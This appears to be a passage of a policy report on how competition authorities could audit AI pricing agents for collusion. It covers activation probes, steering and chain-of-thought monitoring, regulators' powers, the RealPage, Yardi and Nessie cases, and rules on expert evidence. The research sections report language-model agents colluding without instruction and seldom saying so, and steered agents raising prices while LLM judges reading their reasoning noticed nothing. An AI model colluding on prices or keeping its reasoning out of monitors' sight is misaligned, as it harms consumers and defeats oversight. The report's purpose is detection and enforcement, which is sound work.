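In the standard pricing experiments, nobody tells the agents to collude. If a firm gave its agents that instruction, an auditor could find it in the prompt. Uninstructed collusion is therefore the closest to tacit collusion, and the detection results for it are the weakest. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that approved each other's work although a software fault kept them from checking it properly. This happened in 229 of 480 rounds. The best of five methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. The agents stated the collusion in only two of the 229 rounds, and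 Rose and colleagues can't yet tell whether the rest were deliberate or poor judgement. On another set of uninstructed episodes, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) uses a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It translates activations into the words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. Just before replying, 86% of colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among the top candidates, compared with 33% of the same agents under honest instructions. The paper's detector looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with anyone else. It scored 0.92 on committee votes but 0.52 where honest agents had different roles.

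This detector would be hard to apply to pricing. It requires all the agents to run on the same model, and competing firms may use different ones. It also compares each pair of agents with the agents outside that pair, so it can't work in a market with only two sellers. Probes in general require access to the model's activations, which a shop that rents a model over the internet doesn't have, so the authority would have to obtain them from the company that runs the model.

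### Changing the activations

A probe can pick up a feature that has no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the internal representations of "hot" and "negative" in the player who received the secret card signals. The player then read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had almost no effect.

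When Mohsin and Rahman erased the direction that their probe had learned, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction did not reduce the rate. But adding the learned direction to agents that had refused did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman think the direction represents having a collusive goal rather than deciding to act on it.

Riemer and colleagues compared pricing agents' activations in rounds that led towards higher joint profits with those in rounds that led towards lower ones, then added or subtracted the difference while the agents reasoned. The profit-based Collusion Index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the strength and sign of this adjustment. They also had seven other language models read the agents' reasoning and judge whether the agents were colluding. The average estimate stayed between 32 and 34% throughout, and no judge's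 estimates tracked the change in prices.

This is good evidence that an agent's prices can change a great deal while its written reasoning looks the same. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because the researchers altered the activations from outside. When they instead told the agent in its prompt to collude, the judges noticed a difference in the text.

### What the agent writes

Chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. An authority can read it without access to the network, which makes it the easiest internal evidence to collect. Its value as evidence depends on whether it reflects how the model sets the price.

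Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this on nine language models in the standard market, with two and then three firms. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and in each round the agent explained its thinking before it chose a price. For the two-firm market, Lee and Park compared what the agent wrote with what it did in three steps:

1. A separate language model listed the causal claims in each explanation, such as "my competitor's price affects my profit". Claims that appeared in at least five rounds became arrows in a stated graph.
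2. Statistical tests checked whether past values of one variable, such as the rival's price, helped to predict the next value of another. Each link they found became an arrow in a behavioural graph.
3. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the two graphs matched on the agent's own price, demand and profit and the rival's price.

Lee and Park checked the first step by hand on 40 explanations and confirmed 119 of the 137 claims the model listed. With three firms, they used a simpler test, comparing the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped predict the agent's own. They also classified each explanation and each price as competitive, cooperative or neutral and measured the mismatch between the two, where 0 means no mismatch.

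The published two-firm index needs a correction. The paper's appendix gives Nash and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316, but the market's demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.338. One model's average under one prompt was 1.04, above the maximum of 1, so the published scores probably use the lower figures. The table shows the published and corrected scores for five of the nine models.

| Model | Index, two firms (published) | Index, two firms (corrected) | Index, three firms | Match between graphs, two firms | Mismatch in intent, two firms |
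|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 described the influences on its prices more accurately than any other model but still earned more than the Nash profit in both markets. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between the match and the index. They conclude that monitoring the chain of thought cannot be the only safeguard against collusion.

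That conclusion is sound, but the paper's subtitle goes further, claiming that such monitoring cannot detect collusion. Lee and Park measured whether explanations were accurate, and an accurate explanation of cooperative pricing would help a regulator detect it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced highest and gave openly cooperative explanations, which would have warned a regulator who read them. The study doesn't report how many collusive runs a reader would have identified.

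Sonnet's low score for matching graphs may also come from the method. In a typical three-firm run, it settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. The statistical tests can detect influence only when prices move, so an agent that would punish a price cut but never sees one appears to ignore its rivals. The measure of intent has a similar weakness because it counts a price equal to the rival's last price as neutral, even if both firms are charging 1.78.

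Other evidence suggests that an auditor who relied on the agents' stated reasoning would raise false alarms and also miss real collusion. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some models wrote about price wars but never started one. In the episodes that Rose and colleagues examined, agents almost never mentioned the collusion. Omissions are likely to become the bigger problem, since frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. Keppo and colleagues treat their pricing agents' reasoning as only suggestive and consider measuring prices the only feasible diagnostic for now.

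### Whose intent it would be

Suppose an agent writes, "I will hold at 1.78, because a cut would start a price war." The text-messaging case showed that even a manager's email saying this would not prove an agreement under American law, so the agent's sentence can hardly prove one either.

It is also unclear whose intent the sentence would express, since perhaps nobody at the firm read the text. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) mentions that the legal literature has not settled the question of liability without human intent to collude. In the EU, the firm would be responsible for the agent much as it is for an employee, but that alone would not make an independent reaction to public prices a concerted practice.

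The agent's stated reasoning is more useful if someone at the firm saw it. If a log shows that a manager opened the explanations every week and left the agent running, that is evidence of what the manager knew. The explanations could also include information the agent should not have had, such as a competitor's unpublished occupancy or a message from a competitor's agent. That would point to contact between the firms, and an investigator could then look for the data flow.

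A feature in the activations is weaker evidence of intent than a written sentence, because no employee could have seen it and somebody has to interpret it. The defence could easily respond by citing Mohsin and Rahman's own reading, that their probe detects a goal more than a decision. Evidence of intent is more likely to come from the firm's prompts and messages, which people wrote.

### What an accuracy figure is worth

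Even if the rules on expert evidence let a probe's result into court, the judge would need to know how likely a flagged agent is to be colluding, which the AUROC doesn't show. Mohsin and Rahman's probe for decisions had an AUROC of 0.91 in the normal test, but it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Suppose an authority used a probe like that on 10,000 pricing agents, 100 of which were colluding. It would flag 45 of the colluders and 99 of the 9,900 honest agents, so only 31% of the flagged agents would be colluding, which falls short of "more likely than not". If 1,000 of the 10,000 were colluding, 83% of the flagged agents would be. Nobody knows the true proportion of colluders, but an authority that had already picked out markets with unusually high prices could argue for a higher one.

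The false-alarm rate may not hold either. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a different probe between committee votes and code review without resetting its threshold, the rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. If 100 of the 10,000 agents were colluding and 45% of them were still caught, a 4% false-alarm rate would mean that about 10% of the flagged agents were colluding.

A probe for pricing would also need labelled examples, and tacit collusion has no secret instruction that could supply the labels. Researchers would have to label each agent by its behaviour, such as whether it punished a forced price cut. A probe trained on those labels could predict the result of a deviation test without running one. That might help an authority that monitors thousands of agents decide which to examine, but in court the defence would ask for the deviation test itself.

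## Agencies' technical units and the pricing software they have examined

An authority needs a frozen copy of each firm's policy and staff who can use it to run a deviation test. Several competition authorities have hired data scientists and engineers, and most can compel firms to hand over software, but few can order a firm to run a test. In the authorities' pricing cases so far, the software mostly followed fixed rules or used competitors' data.

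### Who would do the work

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published the most about its technical staff. It began hiring data scientists and other specialists for a new unit in 2018. The unit had almost 50 people in 2022, according to *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies*, and later more than 80, according to Tech Policy Press' *Who Are Tech Experts and What Can They Bring to Competition Enforcement*. The CMA's technical staff now work in its Data, Technology and Insight directorate, alongside behavioural scientists, forensic specialists and experts in business strategy. The separate Digital Markets Unit supervises the largest technology companies. Menon reported in *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk* (2026) that the unit's staff had fallen by 16% since it gained its powers.

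The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) reports that the authority is screening for algorithmic collusion and has built the expertise to investigate algorithmic systems. It describes this work in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether CMA staff have ever run a firm's pricing policy. The CMA also advises firms that price with language models to test differently worded prompts and to consider explicitly instructing the model not to collude. That instruction could backfire, as it did with the small model that Riemer and colleagues tested.

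The European Commission's competition department appointed its first Chief Technology Officer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, in October 2025. He is a professor at Imperial College London, according to MLex (2025), and co-wrote the Commission's 2019 report on competition policy in the digital era. The Commission's organisation chart of September 2026 places one unit under him, Data Analysis and Technology, but gives no staff numbers. The unit has three teams, according to the Commission's job advertisement, *Call for interest EC/2025/COMP/469645* (2025): one for data science, one for forensic IT and one that helps investigators search company documents with AI. The Commission has announced that it opened a number of investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Perkins Coie's *Recent Algorithmic Pricing Developments UK and EU*.

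The US Justice Department has told Congress in a budget document that its Antitrust Division must invest in data scientists and technologists because a typical investigation now produces millions of records. EDRM's *DOJ Antitrust Division's Reported AI Use Raises the eDiscovery Bar* (2026) discusses reports that the division also uses AI to review documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, created an Office of Technology in 2023. But when the FTC (2026) described its work to the Senate, it named four components that do this work, and the Office of Technology was not one of them. The omission suggests that the office doesn't have a central role, though it doesn't prove that the FTC closed it.

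Both countries also pay informants. The Justice Department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in January 2026 for information about bid rigging in online used-car auctions. DLA Piper (2026) expects that engineers, data scientists and product managers could be among the next whistleblowers, since they can see how an algorithmic arrangement works. The CMA offers informants up to £250,000 and has extended its leniency policy to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. An engineer can report that a program pools competitors' data, but no one can report that a policy has learned to punish price cuts if no employee has noticed. Tips will therefore help least in the cases that most need an audit.

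*Algorithms and Competition* (2019), a joint study by the French and German competition authorities, is the best-known official account of how to examine a pricing algorithm. It covers algorithms that carry out an existing cartel, algorithms that several competitors get from one supplier, and separate algorithms that end up with parallel prices. It suggests that investigators read the source code, compare past inputs with past outputs, run the algorithm on invented inputs, and compare it with a simpler algorithm that people can interpret. Only the first method requires source code, and the last resembles policy distillation.

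In a submission to a Canadian consultation on algorithmic pricing, Marty and Warin (2025) quote the joint study and warn that regulators may miss a learned strategy if they review only the code, and may have to test algorithms in controlled simulations.

Lufthansa's fares on German domestic routes rose by about 25 to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin collapsed in 2017, and the airline pointed to its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. The authority decided in 2018 not to open formal proceedings, partly because easyJet had entered the routes and fares had come down. It had compared fares before and after the collapse and didn't need to know how the software worked.

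The Dutch authority, the ACM, published a paper in 2020 on how it would oversee algorithms. The oversight it describes starts with the firm's own explanations and goes as far as its data and code. Canada's Competition Bureau, which has a branch for digital enforcement and intelligence, ran the consultation to which Marty and Warin contributed. The Bureau has since drawn attention to the efficiencies and risks of algorithmic pricing, according to Morrison Foerster, which expects the scrutiny to continue.

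### Demanding code and ordering tests

Under a general power to demand information, an authority can usually obtain source code, trained models, prompts and price logs, because the firm or its vendor holds these records. If the authority can copy the policy, its own staff can run the tests. A power to make the firm run a test matters when the authority cannot copy the policy, for example because it runs on a rented language model, or when the firm's logs lack information the auditor needs.

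| Power | Who must comply | What the authority can demand | Can it order a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil investigative demand | Anyone likely to hold relevant material | Documents and data, written answers, testimony | No express power |
| FTC order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Most businesses | Written reports and answers to specific questions | No express power |
| US discovery, once a lawsuit has begun | Mainly the parties | Documents and data to inspect, copy or test | The other side may run its own tests |
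| EU Regulation 1/2003 | Firms and their associations | Necessary information, copies of records, explanations during inspections | No express power |
| UK Competition Act 1998 | Anyone with relevant material, including some firms abroad | Documents and information | No express power |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Anyone, but only for the CMA's digital markets work | Information, including information that the person must first generate | Yes |

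A civil investigative demand is a compulsory request that the Justice Department or the FTC can send before suing. The agencies can send it to competitors and vendors as well as the suspect, which is useful because a deviation test needs every significant seller's policy. In Europe, Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission request information, inspect business premises and fine firms up to 1% of their turnover for misleading answers, but it doesn't mention algorithms. The EU's later Digital Markets Act explicitly lets the Commission demand access to data and algorithms and information about testing. That law applies to the largest online platforms, so a chain of petrol stations would normally fall outside it.

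The UK's CMA has the most explicit power. Under section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can require a person to perform "a specified demonstration or test" or to change its usual conduct towards some or all of its users. Ordering a seller to lower its price for a week would in effect be a live deviation test. The CMA can also require people to collect and keep information they would not otherwise record. For a pricing policy, this could include the probability of each possible price, without which the regret audit doesn't work.

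If a firm fails to comply, the CMA can enter its premises or use its equipment remotely to watch the test. It can also appoint an outside expert, called a skilled person, to write a report at the firm's expense. Both powers apply to a narrower group than section 69 does. A skilled person can examine a firm that the CMA has designated, is considering for designation, or suspects of breaking the digital markets rules. Only designated firms and firms under a breach investigation have to give the CMA access to watch a test.

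Section 69, in force since January 2025, lets the CMA send a notice to any person, including a small shop that sells through a large platform, but only for its digital markets work. That work centres on firms with strategic market status. To designate a firm, the CMA must find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. In October 2025 it designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

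A cartel investigation into hotels or petrol stations falls under the Competition Act 1998, which lets the CMA demand documents and information but gives it no similar power to require tests. McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, explain that the 2024 Act extended the CMA's reach abroad, to firms under investigation or with a UK connection and to data on foreign servers. That helps with pricing software, since many vendors are American. The CMA would still have to ask the vendor for a copy of the policy and run the tests itself.

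The UK has another route suited to tacit collusion, the market investigation, in which the CMA studies a whole market and can impose binding remedies. The CMA thinks it may be able to use such an investigation to fix problems caused by coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding.

### The FTC's questions about personalised prices

On 28 October 2026 the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to nine companies: JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The companies have until 12 December to reply. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the orders concern the use of personal data to set individual prices and pay. They don't concern collusion, and a shop that charges each customer a different price may still be competing hard for all of them.

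The orders are still relevant to a pricing audit because the FTC demanded the inputs, tools and procedures that firms with gig workers use to adjust pay and prices. In 2024 the FTC had sent similar orders to eight consultancies and software suppliers, but it now considers that study a mistake and says it learned nothing from it about actual pricing decisions. When firms share pricing software, asking only the users may also be inadequate, since a hotel or landlord may not know what the vendor does with its data. An auditor would probably need to question both the vendor and the firms that use its software.

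### Shared software and the data that go in

Pricing software used as evidence in a case can be easy to understand. In 2016 the CMA found that two online sellers of posters, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site. They carried out the agreement with repricing software, which only did what they had set it to do. GB eye reported the arrangement and escaped a fine, and Trod paid £163,371.

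The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the department later added several large landlords as defendants. The complaint accused RealPage of collecting current, private data on rents and leases from competing landlords and using it to recommend rents to all of them. Part of the software relied on machine-learning models trained on the pooled data, but the lawyers did not have to show what the models had learned. They relied on contracts, marketing and internal messages, including one in which a landlord described the use of other subscribers' data as "classic price fixing". They also challenged ordinary software settings that made recommendations easier to accept than to reject, and others that restrained rent cuts.

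The settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 follows the same approach. Abigail Slater, who then led the Antitrust Division, said that "competing companies must make independent pricing decisions", according to EDRM. Besides limiting the use of competitors' private data, the terms require RealPage to:

- avoid models that estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the prices of competing users;
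- stop surveying landlords for competitively sensitive information;
- keep private market data and pricing strategies out of its meetings with users;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court and cooperate in the case against the landlords.

A monitor can check the terms of the RealPage settlement by tracing data, reading settings and attending meetings. The terms don't limit the rents that the software recommends or require anyone to test how it reacts to a competitor's rent cut. If the models learned from year-old data to keep rents high, RealPage could comply while tenants kept overpaying. The settlement removes the channel through which landlords might have coordinated, which was the subject of the complaint.

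According to Morrison Foerster, in the third quarter of 2026 the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, a federal court let a group of states pursue RealPage and three landlords, and the District of Columbia settled with more defendants in its own case. Later auditors can learn little from a settlement because it ends the case without a court deciding how the software behaved.

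The CMA's investigation of hotel data is also about information. It opened the case in February 2026 against Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar, whose STR analytics tool the hotel chains use. According to *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), the CMA suspects the chains of sharing sensitive information through the tool. It planned to gather information until August and had not formed a view on whether anyone broke the law. To decide, it will have to establish what each chain could learn about the others, which doesn't require testing a pricing policy.

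### Reading Yardi's source code

Lawyers and experts did examine the code in Mach v. Yardi Systems, a private lawsuit in California. Tenants accused Yardi, which sells rent-setting software called Revenue IQ, of pooling landlords' confidential rents and using them to recommend prices to their competitors. The two sides agreed to first address whether the software used one customer's data to calculate recommendations for another. Yardi gave the tenants' lawyers a copy of the source code.

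The case ended because Judge Michael Markman of the Alameda County Superior Court found, in an order of 6 October 2025, that Revenue IQ was not capable of using one landlord's data to recommend rents to another. The tenants had described a "give to get" deal in which each landlord handed over private data and received prices based on everyone else's, but the code showed that no such exchange took place.

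Rivals' rents did reach the software in other ways. Yardi's agents phoned landlords, pretending to be prospective tenants, and Yardi stored the rents they were quoted. A landlord using Revenue IQ could then choose comparable properties, typically three to five for each type of flat, whose rents could affect the recommendation. One optional rule for predicting vacancies over the next 30 days also used nationwide weights that Yardi calculated from combined data. The judge accepted that a rent collected by phone could be commercially sensitive even if it was public. But a landlord tricked into revealing a rent hasn't agreed to share it.

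The tenants argued that a pricing algorithm can violate the law without using competitors' information. That may be right, but they still needed evidence tending to exclude independent action, and they had built their complaint around the exchange of data. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the ruling as the first at summary judgment in an algorithmic price-fixing case. Koenig reported in *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit* (2025) that Yardi's lawyers call it the first to reject such claims by examining the source code itself.

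Yardi then relied on the same code in a federal case in Washington state, according to Dixon's *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit* (2025). That court had let the tenants' claims proceed in 2024, as Wilson Sonsini's *Latest Ruling Relating to Pricing Software Highlights Antitrust Risks* (2024) recounts, based on allegations that nobody had yet checked against the software.

Reading the code worked because the question was which data the program used. If no part of a program passes one landlord's rents to another landlord's calculation, the program can't use them. The same inspection would show whether a learned policy receives a competitor's price, but not whether it would respond to a price cut by starting a price war. Yardi, which benefits from a broad reading of its win, describes the ruling as confirming that Revenue IQ doesn't violate California's antitrust law (Yardi,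 2025). The judge ruled more narrowly that these tenants had no evidence of an agreement.

California's AB 325 took effect after the ruling. It also covers competitors' non-confidential data, including the kind of rent data that Yardi collected by phone, so it would probably apply to Revenue IQ. Tenants would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

### Fixed rules on Turkish marketplaces

The Turkish Competition Board has examined pricing tools that follow rules simple enough for any programmer to explain. Trendyol, Hepsiburada and Amazon Turkey each offered the independent sellers on their marketplaces a tool that changed prices automatically, for instance to match another seller. The Board opened a full investigation in October 2023, inspected all three companies and collected data and internal documents. It accepted commitments from Trendyol and Hepsiburada and closed their part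 of the case without finding that they had broken the law.

Amazon withdrew its offer of commitments, argued that its tool was optional and good for competition, and announced that it would drop the tool in Turkey. The Board continued the case. Its investigators recommended a fine, according to Gide's *The Turkish Competition Board Clears Amazon Turkey* (2026), but the Board cleared the company.

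Economists from the Board's research department examined the rules that the tools followed, how many sellers used them and how steadily, and how prices for selected products moved over time. Relatively few sellers used the tools, and many of those used them only occasionally. The economists found no evidence that Amazon's tool had led sellers to coordinate or made prices rigid, but warned that rules for matching other sellers' prices could do so if more sellers used them consistently.

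The warning fits Brown and MacKay's model of simple pricing rules. It also means the clearance depends on how sellers used the tool in the period the Board studied, so a marketplace where most sellers switched on price matching could produce a different result. For an authority with a modest budget, usage rates are a sensible place to start because they are easy to obtain from a platform, and a tool that hardly anyone uses is unlikely to explain high prices across a market.

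### Italian air fares

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, came closest to a general audit of an industry's pricing algorithms. It opened an inquiry into fares between the mainland and Sicily and Sardinia in November 2023 and adopted its final report in December 2025. According to Barbano (2025), this was the first inquiry of its kind after a 2023 decree widened the authority's powers.

For *Algoritmi di prezzo nel trasporto aereo passeggeri sulle rotte nazionali* (2025), AGCM asked the main airlines how their pricing systems worked. The authority also created fictitious customers with different devices, operating systems and browsing histories and compared the fares they were offered, a technique called sock-puppet auditing. It then analysed more than 20 million prices that passengers had paid, and compared the island routes with similar ones elsewhere.

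The pricing systems were mostly traditional. An airline's managers define a set of fare classes in advance, and the system assigns tickets to them according to demand and how full the flight is. AI and machine learning were not yet widely used, although several airlines were testing them on a limited number of routes, services or functions. The airlines' systems differed considerably in their rules, their inputs and how often analysts intervened.

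The AGCM found no collusion, either in how the algorithms worked or in how prices moved. Within a single market, the most expensive airline's average fare could be about 80% above the cheapest one's, and airlines differed in how steeply fares rose before departure. The average one-way ticket in 2023 cost about €70, and roughly 80% of passengers paid less than €100. High fares clustered around Christmas and in summer, when demand peaks. Using fictitious customers, the AGCM found no substantial evidence that prices were tailored to a person's device or browsing history.

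This is reasonable evidence against a cartel that sets one common fare, but weaker evidence that prices were competitive. Airlines with different costs and customers could each charge more than the Nash price and still have very different fares. The comparison with similar routes is also limited, because each airline uses the same pricing system on all its routes, without adapting it to the islands. If the systems kept fares high everywhere, the island routes would look normal. Ruling that out would require an estimate of costs and demand.

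Fictitious customers can't reveal punishment either. An auditor can use them to query a system without the firm's cooperation, which is very useful for testing whether two shoppers see different prices. But finding out how an airline reacts to a rival's cheaper ticket requires changing the rival's price, which a fictitious customer can't do.

The inquiry found that some airlines run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign customers to different prices for the same flight to learn how demand responds. The regret audit needs prices that were set at random. An authority could request the records of these tests, including the probability of each price, and estimate whether an airline would have earned more by charging less. The estimate would cover only the prices that the airline tried, and it may need a more complicated formula for flights with few seats left, since selling a cheap seat today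 can mean losing a more expensive sale later. Because the data already exist, the authority would not have to order an airline to run experiments.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

The FTC's claim about Project Nessie is closer to tacit collusion than the other cases here. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, mainly over how it treats sellers on its marketplace. The complaint also covers Nessie, an algorithm Amazon used for its own retail prices. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted which products other online shops would also mark up if Amazon raised its price, and that Amazon then raised those prices and kept them high once the others followed. The FTC puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion.

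Amazon says the FTC has mischaracterised Nessie. According to the company, the tool was meant to stop price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, and Amazon scrapped it years ago because it didn't work as intended.

No one claims that the other shops agreed to anything. The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and doesn't require an agreement. In 2024 the judge let the FTC's claims go forward. But in an earlier case, from 1984, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against petrol additive makers over practices that made parallel pricing easier. Without an agreement, the court required signs of oppressive conduct, such as proof of an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason.

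Under that standard, the dispute centres on Amazon's internal documents about Nessie's purpose. An audit using the old code and data could also test Amazon's explanation that the tool protected against unsustainably low prices. If it did, it should mostly have acted on products whose prices had fallen close to cost. If it also raised prices on products with healthy margins, Amazon's account would be hard to believe. But the FTC alleges that Nessie carried out a strategy that people at Amazon understood and chose, whereas a self-learning policy might leave no documents of this kind.

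### What nobody has published yet

No authority has published an audit of a self-learning pricing policy. The published examinations used some of the methods that such an audit would combine, on simpler software:

| Audit method | Closest published example | What it was used to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of code and documents | Yardi, RealPage, Project Nessie | Where data went and what people intended |
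| Analysis of past prices | Turkish marketplaces, Italian airlines | Whether prices looked coordinated |
| Queries from outside | Italian airlines | Whether fares depended on the customer |
| Deviation test on frozen policies | None | |
| Simulation with competitors' policies | None | |
| Reading a trained network | None | |

The gap is partly innocent. The Turkish tools followed fixed rules, and Italian airlines were only experimenting with machine learning, so there was no self-learning policy to audit. Where competitors shared a vendor, a flow of private data was easier to prove than a learned strategy and closer to what the law requires. The Commission and the CMA may also have run tests in investigations that they have not made public.

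The law also gives investigators little reason to spend months on a deviation test in an American or European case about agreements, since a positive result would not establish an agreement. An authority is more likely to try one in a market investigation or an industry inquiry like the Italian one, where it can study a market without accusing anyone. The airlines that are trying out machine learning on a few routes would be good candidates, because they still run their older systems on their other routes and an auditor could compare the two.

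## From an audit result to proof in court

An audit produces a finding about pricing software. A court can count that finding against a company only if the judge accepts the test as reliable and the result is relevant to something the authority must prove.

### Expert evidence under Rule 702

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert witness. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The Supreme Court gave judges a checklist in Daubert (1993), a case about a drug that parents blamed for birth defects:

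- whether anyone can test the method, or has done so;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how experts use it;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

Anyone with copies of both frozen policies can repeat a deviation test by forcing the same price cut and comparing the results, so the method is testable. Economists have published such tests and criticised them in print. But no published study gives the test's error rate on commercial pricing software, there is no standard protocol, and researchers still disagree about which result counts as punishment.

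That disagreement need not keep the test out of court. According to the official notes in the U.S. Code, judges may admit experts who use competing methods, and excluding expert testimony is the exception. The expert's side has to show that the method is reliable, which is easier than showing that its result is correct.

Two other points in the notes pose a greater risk to an auditor. An expert should account for obvious alternative explanations, so if a rival cut its price after a forced cut, the auditor would have to subtract the cut an ordinary competitor would have made. The auditor should also check whether prices would have returned to their old level anyway, as they did in most trials with random tables.

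A judge can also exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. An expert who showed that two policies punish price cuts, and then testified that the companies had agreed to raise prices, would face that objection. It would be safer to testify only that undercutting was unprofitable. An error at any step can make the testimony inadmissible, so a judge could exclude testimony based on an otherwise careful audit because the audit examined last month's version of the software.

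An expert may also explain general principles without applying them to the case. Either side could call an economist to describe how independent programs reach high prices, though this would probably help the defence more.

### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 may not apply if a party offers a machine's output without an expert. For example, a vendor might offer a printout in which its own AI tool rates a pricing policy as competitive, and call as a witness an employee who only ran the tool.

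Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the reliability standards of Rule 702 to such output. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, decided not to advance it for now. The committee rewrote the proposal so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system produced the output, and planned to consult technology specialists in the autumn.

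The prospects for proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 look poor. In May, any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The draft still shows what judges may want to know about an audit that relies on machine learning, such as a probe of a network's activations. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would have courts consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually reject the evidence. The party offering it could still get it admitted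 if an expert describes how the system was trained and presents validation studies showing a low error rate.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules already deal with experts who use AI tools, as Solum (2026) reports in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. He would instead extend the ban on hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. A court could then use a pricing agent's written reasoning as proof of why the agent kept its price high only if the reasoning fit one of the hearsay exceptions. An investigator could more easily use the text just to show that a manager had read it, because hearsay rules don't cover that use.

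### Review in the EU and the UK

EU courts have no comparable test for admitting evidence. They can consider almost anything, and the parties argue about how much it proves. The courts leave the Commission some latitude on complex economic questions. But since Tetra Laval (2005), a merger case, they have checked whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data, and supports its conclusion.

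The Intel case shows how closely courts may examine a regulator's calculations. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly over rebates to computer makers, and calculated whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched them. In 2022 the General Court found errors in the calculations and annulled both the finding on rebates and the fine. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024.

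A court can also overturn a decision based on a sound model if the company had no chance to respond to that model. In 2013 the Commission blocked UPS's purchase of TNT, another parcel company, relying partly on a statistical model of future prices. The final version differed from the one it had discussed with UPS. In 2019 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the decision, because UPS might have defended itself better if it had seen the final model. An authority that changed the pass mark of a pricing audit after hearing the firm's objections would run the same risk.

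In the UK, a company can appeal a cartel decision to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reconsiders the merits, hears experts and can substitute its own decision. The CMA must prove the infringement on the balance of probabilities. If a company challenges a decision from a market investigation, where the CMA accuses nobody of breaking the law, the Tribunal applies the narrower principles of judicial review and mainly considers whether the CMA acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. An audit with a modest error rate would be easier to defend in a market investigation than in a cartel case.

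### What both sides need to repeat the test

Whichever court hears the case, the authority would need:

- **The version in use.** This means the trained policy, prompt, model version and settings that produced the disputed prices, with a digital fingerprint to prove that nobody has altered the copy.
- **Logs.** These should contain the inputs the policy received, the prices it chose, the probabilities of the other prices if it chose at random, and any human overrides.
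- **Random seeds.** With the seeds and the same software, the defence can repeat each run. Seeds alone don't make a rented language model's answers repeatable.
- **A protocol fixed in advance.** The authority should write down the rivals, demand settings, sizes of price cuts and pass mark before it sees a result. Otherwise it could run four demand settings and rely on the worst.
- **A measured error rate.** The auditors must have tried the test on algorithms known to be collusive and on others known to be competitive, ideally ones that resemble the defendant's.
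- **Access for the defence.** The firm's experts need to rerun the test and try changes of their own.

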